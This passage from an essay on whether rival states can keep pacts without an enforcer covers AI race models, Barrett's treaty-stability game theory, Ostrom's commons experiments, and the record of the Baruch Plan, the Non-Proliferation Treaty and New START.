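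Conitzer then supposes that if a disaster is going to happen, a single attempt is enough to cause it. With r at 1.5, both players want to hold back if the other does, but a player whose rival has already gone ahead may as well do the same. He compares this to two neighbours in a duplex house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other can't save the house by not lighting any. It seems strange that they would ever get into this situation, and Conitzer's best explanation is that they always lit small candles out of habit, and now the shops sell only large ones. Similarly, AI developers are used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous systems.

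The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite, that states will race even when they think catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Tan's *The Suicide Region* similarly models the race between the United States and China as a contest in which each side moves early for fear that the other will. But a risk of death is no smaller for the government that takes it just because others share it. If the chance of disaster is high enough, racing is a bad bet for a state whose rival has stopped. The argument works when a state expects its rival to go ahead anyway, so it is mainly about distrust.

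*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates when distrust starts to matter. In its model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome depends closely on capability, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, racing and pausing are both stable, and which one the states choose depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

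When the states are unequal, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In this model, a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and without the risk, so the results apply better to an agreement to proceed carefully than to one that gives up the technology for good.

The parties may disagree about how likely a disaster is. If a disaster would bring a loss of 95, a government that puts the chance at 1 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 5 per cent is in an assurance game. The second government would keep a pact with a partner that shared its fears, but in a single round the first would break the pact whatever anyone promised. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks in the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe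 as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to later work. Evidence of a higher risk could persuade the more optimistic government to comply, as a penalty would, but that government would have reason to suspect warnings from a rival that wanted it to stop.

### Why a treaty among many stays small

When an agreement has only two parties, a breach has an obvious victim who can respond, but when it has many, each can hope that the others will carry on without it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two economic models to examine what a treaty can achieve when no third party can enforce it. In both models, if many countries share the resource, a treaty can do little better than no treaty.

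A chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through Barrett's standard example. N identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut, or "abate". Each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. Abating q units costs a country q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

A country acting alone abates until the next unit would cost it as much as it gains, which happens at q = 1. If m countries sign a treaty and maximize their joint payoff, each unit is worth m to the group, so each signatory abates m units. The other N − m countries still abate 1 unit each, so each signatory's payoff is N − m + m²/2.

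Consider a signatory that leaves. It cuts its own abatement from m to 1, which saves (m² − 1)/2. It also loses some benefits. Its own abatement falls by m − 1, and each of the m − 1 remaining signatories abates one unit less because the group is smaller, so the total loss is 2(m − 1). Leaving pays if

(m² − 1)/2 > 2(m − 1), which simplifies to m > 3.

Whether a treaty is stable does not depend on N, the number of countries in the world, so a treaty of four is unstable whether there are ten countries or two hundred. With ten countries, the payoffs are as follows.

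| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to a signatory that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With three signatories, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, which counts as stable in this example. A treaty of three achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation if there are ten countries in total, and about 0.1 per cent if there are a hundred.

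The number three comes from these particular payoffs. The FAO chapter lists other versions in which anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. But with many countries, a large treaty forms in these versions only if full cooperation would benefit them little more than no cooperation, so treaties tend to be smallest when cooperation would help most.

The example suits problems like climate change, where each country's contribution helps a little. It suits weapons less well, because of the harm a single holdout can do. It also leaves out the possibility that a country signs and then breaks its promise.

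### Who does the punishing?

In Barrett's example, the only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members do slightly less, which is in their own interest. A harsher penalty would deter more, but someone has to carry it out. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that punishing usually hurts the punishers too, and that larger breaches require larger punishments, which hurt them more. Each member would rather leave the job to the others, so punishment has its own free-rider problem.

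The parties may also be tempted to forgive a breach. Under the grim trigger, two parties get 1 each for ever after a breach, although they could get 3 each by cooperating again. The party that broke the pact can apologise and propose this, and the injured party would gain by accepting. But if everyone expects forgiveness, a breach brings 5 now and 3 afterwards, so the threat deters nobody. Game theorists call a pact "renegotiation-proof" if the parties would not want to abandon its punishments when the time came to impose them.

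Barrett thinks this rules out the optimistic reading of the folk theorem for treaties, because countries can and often do renegotiate. Two players can still sustain full cooperation, he writes, but with three or more it may be impossible. The payoffs in the abatement example suggest why. With two countries cooperating fully, one that breaks the treaty gains 0.5. The other can cancel this gain in the next round by abating half a unit less, which saves it more than it loses. With a hundred countries, the breaker gains about 4,900. To cancel that, the other 99 would have to reduce their own abatement so much that each would lose about 1,176 compared with carrying on as before, so they would have a strong motive to forgive the breaker.

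Countries can avoid the free-riding problem by asking less of one another. Barrett describes "consensus treaties" that every country signs because the obligations are light enough to enforce. A long list of signatories or a good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has overcome free-riding. In a pact against catastrophe, light obligations might leave most of the danger in place.

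### What can rescue a treaty

One remedy is a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty has no force unless a certain number of countries belong to it. Suppose the ten countries in the table set the minimum at ten. Any country that leaves then ends the treaty and gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, so each country does better to stay and get 50.

The others may not carry out their threat to tear up the treaty. If one country left, the remaining nine could ignore the clause and get 41.5 each, far more than the 9.5 they would get with no treaty. A country that foresees this will leave. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, use a simpler model in which the threat is credible. Each country either abates or does not. If abating costs a country 5 and brings every country 1, five members just break even. When one leaves, the other four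 get 4 each for a cost of 5 and have no reason to continue, so the treaty holds at exactly the size where it needs every member.

This reasoning is more encouraging for weapons than for pollution. If one country rearms, the others that gave up a decisive weapon may be worse off than with no pact, so their threat to abandon the pact is credible. But the same clause lets a single government that cares little about the pact, or wants concessions for joining, stop it from ever taking effect.

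Another remedy is a penalty that benefits the punisher. In the two-party game, the breaker could make amends by keeping the agreement for one period while the injured party breaks it. The breaker gets 0 and the injured party gets 5, and both then return to 3, so the injured party prefers punishing to forgiving immediately. The penalty deters a breach discovered after one period if δ is at least two thirds, and a party that patient would also rather accept the penalty than put it off. The grim trigger requires a δ of only 0.5, but this threat is easier to believe.

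For a dangerous technology, letting the injured party also do what the pact forbids could defeat the pact's purpose, so compensation would have to come in money or trade. Barrett thinks the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty were credible mainly because members worried that production would otherwise move to countries outside it. He doubts that payments to reluctant countries can do much alone, since someone has to ensure that the rich countries pay. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he recommends breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements.

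A treaty may also need a paid inspector. Barrett argues that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving can deter cheating "free-of-charge", because a member that cheats does no more damage than one that leaves. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this holds only if countries can detect every breach at no cost. Their model adds an agency, funded by the members, that audits countries at random and fines those it catches cheating. In the model, if abatement costs a country 5 and brings every country a benefit of 1, cheating saves 4. With a fine of 8, the agency must audit each member with a probability of one half to deter cheating. If paying for this costs each member 2, the treaty needs seven members to break even instead of five. If the audits miss one breach in five, it needs eight.

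Inspection therefore makes treaties possible in fewer cases, but larger when they do form. The weak point is the fine, which McEvoy and Stranlund assume the agency can impose. The FAO chapter notes that nobody can make a country accept a penalty from the International Court of Justice. Members could pay a deposit in advance, which would help if it were large compared with the gain from cheating, but it probably wouldn't be for a party that hopes to gain a decisive lead. Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that outside coercion could also displace states' own willingness to keep an agreement, as some studies of private contracts suggest it can for people.

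Finally, the disaster itself may be the penalty for breaking the agreement. Imagine that ten countries can each take a precaution at a cost of 3, and that unless all ten do so, a disaster will cost each of them 20. If the other nine take the precaution, the tenth would save 3 by skipping it but lose 20. The known threshold turns the problem into an assurance game, because every country is needed. Now suppose that nobody knows how many precautions are needed, and that any number from one to ten is equally likely. Each precaution then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to each country and 20 to all ten together. The precaution still costs 3, so each country prefers to skip it. Laboratory experiments have tested both kinds of threshold with groups playing for money.

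This is a serious problem for pacts on new technology, because nobody knows exactly how much development is too much. A government can always argue, perhaps correctly, that one more step will probably be safe.

### Governments as single rational players

All of these models represent a state as one person with stable aims who works out the consequences of each choice and picks the best. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that national decisions result from many smaller contests. In the United States, for example, a party that wants to win the next presidential election may choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct how fast their companies develop AI, but a company with its own plans might resist that direction.

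Turnover in office can make a pact much harder to keep. Suppose a leader cares only about his own time in power and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year. His discount factor is then at most 0.8, however much his country values the future. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, he would keep the pact only if the other side could discover a breach within three years. If a secret weapons programme took five years to discover, he would find it worth starting, and his successors would face most of the punishment.

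Disagreement within a state can also help a pact hold. A minister who wants to cheat may need help from scientists and officials who don't want to, and any of them might tell the other side. The models leave this out, along with anger at being cheated and reluctance to break a promise. These feelings may lead people to punish cheating even when it isn't in their interest, or to keep an agreement they could get away with breaking.

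## Do groups keep agreements when they must police themselves?

The models above predict that people will break a promise whenever they gain by breaking it, and punish others only when they gain by punishing. Researchers can test these predictions by giving groups real money and a chance to cheat one another. In some of the best-known experiments, Ostrom and colleagues compared promises alone, fines alone, and promises backed by fines that the players imposed on one another.

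### Eight players and a shared pool

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who led this work, describes the game in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). In every round, eight players each receive some tokens and divide them between two investments. One pays a fixed amount per token. The other works like a shared fishing ground, where each token earns less as the group puts more in. The group earns the most if its members put a total of 36 tokens into this second investment. If each player considers only his own earnings, theory predicts that each will put in 8, for a total of 64.

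The group's gain from the pool over the fixed investment is proportional to X(72 − X), where X is the total number of tokens in the pool. The gain is largest at 36 tokens, falls to about 40 per cent of that maximum at 64, and is zero at 72.

Players had 10 tokens per round in some experiments and 25 in others, and a cheat with more tokens can do more harm. Suppose the group agrees to put in 36 tokens in total, an average of 4.5 each. A cheat who has 10 tokens and puts them all in gains about 1.9 times as much as they would by keeping the agreement, and reduces each other player's gain by 15 per cent. A cheat with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20, which brings 2.5 times the gain from keeping the agreement and reduces each other player's gain by 43 per cent.

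In the experiments that allowed talking, players left their terminals, discussed face to face what to do, then went back and decided anonymously. Afterwards they learned the group's total but not how much each player had put in. Nobody enforced their promises, so standard game theory predicts that talking will make no difference.

In the experiments with fines, players could see what each person had invested and pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. In theory, nobody will pay, since one player bears the fee while everyone benefits. Most of the results below come from Ostrom (1998), *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, and the 90 per cent figure comes from the Nobel lecture.

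| Condition | Tokens each | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | 37% | No agreement |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | −3% | No agreement |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | Same | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39% | No improvement | No agreement |
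| One talk, fines set by the experimenters | 25 | 85% | 69% | Not given |
| One talk, group adopts its own fines | 25 | 93% | 90% | 4% |
| One talk, group declines fines | 25 | 56% | 56% | 42% |

Talking helped a great deal. With 10 tokens, players broke their agreement only 19 times in 368 decisions. When the total came out too high, they scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make him comply. With 25 tokens, the agreements were shakier. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) reports the same contrast and adds that most later experiments used the smaller endowment, where agreements are easier to keep.

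Players also fined one another far more than theory predicts, but without an agreement, the fees and fines used up everything the group gained from better behaviour. Some fined players took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on people who had invested little, whom they suspected of having fined them.

Among the groups with 25 tokens, those that met once, agreed on a plan and chose their own fines got the best results. But only six groups had this choice, and all their members had played earlier versions of the game. Four of the six adopted fines. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 93 and 56 per cent was due to the fines.

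### Does the sword add anything?

Ostrom's own figures leave some doubt about how much the fines helped. With 25 tokens, groups that talked before every round got 62 per cent of the maximum without any fines. Groups that talked once and then used the experimenters' fines got only slightly more, 69 per cent after paying for them. A second conversation might have achieved what the fines did at lower cost.

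*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* supports this suspicion. Players again drew on a shared resource, and the researchers tested fines and informal agreements separately and together. Fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also make agreements. Agreements worked much better, even without fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a similar result from a later experiment that Ostrom took part in. Players harvested tokens from a shared field on a screen. Talking brought lasting gains, while costly fines did not raise the harvest.

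Yet the economists Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, found that punishment could work very well without any talking. Their players decided how many tokens to give to a common project. Each token given returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four group members, so giving helped the group but left the giver worse off. They tested 18 groups whose members changed every round and 10 whose members stayed together, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Without punishment, contributions fell over time. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose, and in the stable groups they came close to the maximum.

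Differences in the games' payoffs probably explain much of this clash. *Swords without covenants* points out that the earlier successes came from games like Fehr and Gächter's, where costs and benefits are linear. More giving is always better for the group in these games, so everyone can see who is falling short without discussing it. In the pool game, the group does best when the total is neither too low nor too high, so a player who puts in 6 tokens may be greedy or may just have misjudged. Until the group settles on a number, players can be fined without having broken any agreed rule.

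Researchers still disagree about whether fines help once a rule exists. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, suggest that it depends on who made the rule. They compared 40 groups that either voted on their conservation rules or had them imposed, with or without a means of enforcement. Groups that both voted on their rules and could enforce them cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after the researchers took enforcement away.

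Weak enforcement by an outsider can do worse than none. Ostrom's lecture describes an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. People in five villages could talk between rounds, while people in five others faced a limit set from outside, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a private penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the outside rule took more from the imaginary forest than those who could talk. Because inspections were so rare, the result doesn't show how a powerful enforcer would do.

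The case for talking is stronger than the case for fines. Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that researchers have reproduced the effect of talking in various dilemmas in the laboratory and the field. They list several possible reasons, including that people understand the problem better, learn who is likely to cooperate, feel part of a group or bind themselves by promising aloud. The first two should carry over to diplomats, but rival governments seem much less likely to feel part of a group.

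### When a shortfall could cost everyone everything

A player who overuses the pool loses only some money. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes an experiment closer to a catastrophe. Each member of a group of six students received €40. In each of ten rounds, members could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the group had to collect €120 by the end. If it fell short, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. The players saw one another's contributions but could not talk.

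Ten of the groups faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything if they failed, another ten faced a 50 per cent chance and the last ten a 10 per cent chance. A player who gave a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed kept an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent.

Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one group at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The failures at low risk are not very troubling, because the players were better off taking their chances. The five failures at 90 per cent are harder to excuse. Every member would have been far better off if the group had succeeded, everyone knew exactly how much it needed, and the groups missed by only a little. Presumably some members held back in the hope that others would make up the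 difference.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let players exchange proposals and pledges, and also tested what happens when nobody knows how much the group must contribute to avert disaster. The 400 participants played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each player had ten tokens worth 10 cents each, ten worth €1 each, and a separate €20, part of which they would lose in a disaster. Every token contributed returned 5 cents to each player. In the simplest condition, every player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 tokens.

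Most groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In the other two conditions, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, with every value equally likely. Under those conditions, cooperation collapsed and disaster was almost inevitable.

As with the ten countries described earlier, uncertainty about the threshold makes each contribution worth less to the giver than it costs. Once a group has contributed 100 tokens, another expensive token costs the giver €1 and brings them 15 cents in reduced risk and 5 cents back, though it is worth €2 to the group as a whole. A self-interested player would give the token only if the range of possible thresholds shrank from 100 tokens to about 16.

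Better science might narrow the range that far for some dangers. In a later study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small enough. But a modest improvement in knowledge may achieve nothing if it leaves the uncertainty too large.

### Players who cannot answer back

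In those games, the people who caused the disaster also suffered from it. Hauser and colleagues removed that link in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Successive groups of five, called "generations", drew on a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a generation took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next one. If it took more, all later generations got nothing. Later generations could not reward or punish earlier ones.

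When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, usually within a few generations. Most of them did not want to, but a minority took far more than their share, and even one such player could be enough to destroy it. If four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, for example, the total is 60, which destroys the pool.

In another version of the experiment, each generation voted, and every member received the median of the five proposed amounts. Under this rule groups consistently preserved the pool. The moderate majority could outvote the greedy, and people willing to hold back if others did no longer had to worry that their restraint would be wasted. But when some players could ignore the vote, the groups lost the pool again.

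This is encouraging evidence about what people want for their successors, but weaker evidence that they can bind themselves. The experimenters' software applied the median vote and prevented any player from taking more than it allowed, so it was in effect an external enforcer. States that vote on a limit still have to make the outvoted states comply.

### Fisheries, irrigation and forests

Ostrom also looked for groups that had managed without such software. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for ones with comparable information. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation at all. Farmers ran 25 of 47 irrigation systems, and more than 70 per cent of those 25 performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems. Later fieldwork in Nepal, which eventually covered 229 irrigation systems,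 found that farmer-run systems tended to be in better repair, produce more rice and deliver more water to the people at the far end.

In a sample of 163 forests, the 76 that governments had legally protected were no denser than the rest. A study of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users monitored them more. People in these places usually punished rule-breakers, but Ostrom's team found no group that used the grim trigger, in which a single violation ends cooperation permanently.

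Ostrom could not find particular rules that worked everywhere, so she looked for more general features that long-lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. Her "design principles", in the revised form she gives in the lecture, are roughly these:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who bear more of the costs get more of the benefits.
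3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Users, or people accountable to them, monitor both the resource and one another.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, smaller bodies operate within bigger ones.

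A review of over 100 studies found that about two thirds supported the principles. The cases were not a random sample, since scholars choose which villages to write about, and groups that never managed to organise may leave little to study.

Thessfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024), in *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers*, complain that enthusiasts ignore Ostrom's own chapter on failures and her warning that "there are no panaceas". They also dispute the idealized view of the historical village. Most medieval English peasants were unfree, and villages often held together by coercing their members. Even the Spanish irrigation communities that Ostrom admired were controlled by an urban oligarchy by the early modern period. Such cases show that an arrangement can last for centuries even if its members would not have chosen it.

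### Could nuclear or AI powers meet the principles?

A pact among nuclear powers could meet some of the principles fairly easily. The nine states with nuclear weapons are known, and all of them could help write the rules. A standing commission could settle disputes, and national laws could operate beneath an international agreement. States can also meet the seventh principle, since no higher government can overrule their agreements. But companies that wanted to limit AI by agreement might well need their governments' permission.

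Agreeing on fair shares would be harder, because the leading state in a technology gives up the most by stopping, while everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. When members of laboratory groups benefit unequally from cooperation, most of their agreements reflect a concern for equality, and as a result they earn well below what they could.

Even the first principle may not hold for AI. A fishing village can count its boats, but software can be copied, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so the number of parties a pact must bind may grow without anyone deciding that it should. Activity inside a computer is also harder to monitor than a felled tree or a flooded field, which a neighbour can see.

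Graduated penalties seem the worst fit. A farmer who takes water out of turn may have mistaken the day, and a small fine keeps him in the system. A mild first penalty makes no sense if the first breach could kill millions of people or give the offender a decisive lead. Parties could still use them for lesser offences well before the forbidden act, such as a late declaration or a refused inspection.

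Ostrom's villages are also imperfect examples of life without an enforcer. They policed their own forests and canals, but most did so inside states. A farmer who fined his neighbour for stealing water could usually expect the neighbour not to retaliate with armed force, a protection that governments lack when they punish one another.

### From small groups to states

Eight students in a laboratory resemble the nuclear powers in that they are few and meet repeatedly. Their behaviour refutes the claim, which Hobbes comes close to making, that promises without an outside enforcer are always empty. Behaviour in experiments also has some connection with behaviour outside them. Ostrom reports in her lecture a study by Fehr and Leibbrandt of fishers on a Brazilian lake, in which those who gave more in an experiment also used nets with wider mesh, which let young fish escape.

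This evidence doesn't show how often governments would keep a pact. Heads of government answer to voters, generals or a ruling party for what they give up, unlike a student who gives up a few euros in an experiment. They may also have reached office by being unusually competitive. Players in a laboratory know the rules and trust the figures on their screens, whereas rival states usually know much less about each other. Groups find it harder to build working agreements when experimenters restrict information about what others are doing.

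The experimenters also provide more enforcement than first appears. Players impose the fines, called an "internal sword", but the computer collects them. Nobody can refuse to pay, hide tokens or attack the person who imposed the fine. A state punishing another has to use its own trade, money or soldiers, and the other state can retaliate.

Even the successes look less reassuring when a single breach could be fatal. The groups that chose their own fines broke their agreements in only 4 per cent of decisions. But if breaches were independent, eight such players would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting through one round without a breach, and about a 4 per cent chance of getting through ten. A fishery can survive breaches at that rate. People may well be more careful when they know what one breach would do, but half of Milinski's groups still missed their target when missing it meant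 a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

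## Have states kept pacts on weapons of mass destruction?

The United States made the first serious proposal for a pact on atomic weapons in June 1946, ten months after it bombed Hiroshima, when it was still the only country with the bomb. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, said that nobody would have faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the weapon. He proposed international management of the whole dangerous part of the atomic industry.

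### The Baruch Plan

The plan developed from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mostly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. They were about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

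Baruch's speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. It would control supplies of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because its staff would have to know more than anyone else to recognise misuse. Inspection would also be simpler, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be clear evidence of a breach, whereas if countries could run such plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for.

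The Authority would have spread its plants around the world, so a government could have seized one on its own soil. Baruch estimated that the government might then have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore insisted on punishment without a veto, saying, "The bomb does not wait upon debate." Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block action by the Security Council to protect itself or an ally. But Baruch gave the Authority no army. Other states would have had to carry out the punishment, so the Authority would have been at most a partial external enforcer.

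The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto, and also to a plan under which the Americans would give up their bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed roughly the reverse. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first, which is the problem Hobbes described.

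Even some delegates who liked the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", Time reported. The commission adopted its report on the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote suggests that Moscow cared so much about the veto because, with only one ally it could count on, it would have lost most arguments about who had broken the rules. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and a history from OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

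Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, notes that he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The American government thought it needed the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. We can therefore learn little from the failure about what two governments could achieve if both really wanted international control.

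### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires much less of its most powerful members. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

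For many countries, giving up nuclear weapons is an assurance game, in which each prefers to go without them as long as its rivals do too. Argentina and Brazil both had programmes that could have led to a bomb, but neither had much use for one if the other didn't have one. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

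The number of nuclear states has stayed far below early forecasts. In March 1963, when there were four, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

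It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was forecasting what could happen without new agreements, and he may have assumed too readily that countries able to build a bomb would want one. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on weapons in the 1970s. States that did not want a bomb had the least reason not to sign. Still, a government that wants to reassure its neighbours needs a way to show them what it is doing, and a promise that inspectors can check is more convincing than a statement alone.

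Three of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by building weapons. India's case still exposed a weakness in the treaty's bargain, because the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later left. The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, but suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Kristensen, Korda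 and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that it now has about 60 warheads.

Almost four years passed between North Korea's announcement and its test, so other governments had plenty of warning, but they had no punishment they were willing to carry out. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, and an attack would have put Seoul at risk because it is within range of North Korean artillery. Other members have also cheated. Iraq had a secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya gave up its own in 2003. But of all the countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has gone on to test a bomb. The treaty has done fairly well at preventing new nuclear powers, though it would fail the stricter test of keeping every member from getting nuclear weapons.

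### The American and Russian arsenals

States have kept the promise to disarm less well, though the number of warheads fell steeply after the Cold War, as these estimates show. The estimates differ in how they count retired warheads, so small changes from year to year mean little.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 |
| 1985 | 21,392 | 39,197 |
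| 1995 | 10,577 | 27,000 |
| 2005 | 7,700 | 17,000 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 |

The world total of nuclear warheads fell 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction came in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to arms control agreements. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and neither Russia nor the United States had much reason to keep so many weapons.

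The earlier record suggests that treaties had trouble restraining governments that still wanted to build more weapons. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. But both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile, and the total Soviet arsenal more than tripled between 1970 and 1985. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 went much further. The 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles, and both treaties let inspectors visit the other side's bases. They gave each government evidence that the other was making cuts, though they may have mattered less than the change in what the governments wanted.

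The two countries signed the last treaty in this series, New START, in 2010. It limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. It did not cover warheads in storage or for short-range weapons, which together make up more than half of each country's usable stockpile. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 in response to American military support for Ukraine, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. Yet both governments said they would respect the limits until the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

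The simplest theory of repeated games predicts that cooperation with a known end date will unravel before that date. Here the inspections broke down, but both countries remained committed to the numerical limits, perhaps partly because a few hundred extra warheads would not have given either a decisive lead.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the United States had not responded by then. President Donald Trump then wrote online that experts should work on "a new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead, which Cyprus Mail (2026) treated as a rejection. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two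 sides talked. Any such deal produced little. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that there was no dialogue at all.

The United States and Russia each want more countries included in nuclear arms talks, but they want different ones. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying that true arms control is impossible without China. American opponents of New START argued that it left the United States with too few deployed weapons to deter Russia and China together. China has about 620 warheads, and Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that this gives it less reason to accept limits than countries with more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling would either let China build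 up or require the United States and Russia to make enormous cuts. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that the Kremlin says it cannot ignore British and French weapons. Each demand is reasonable, but meeting both would expand the negotiation from two countries to five.

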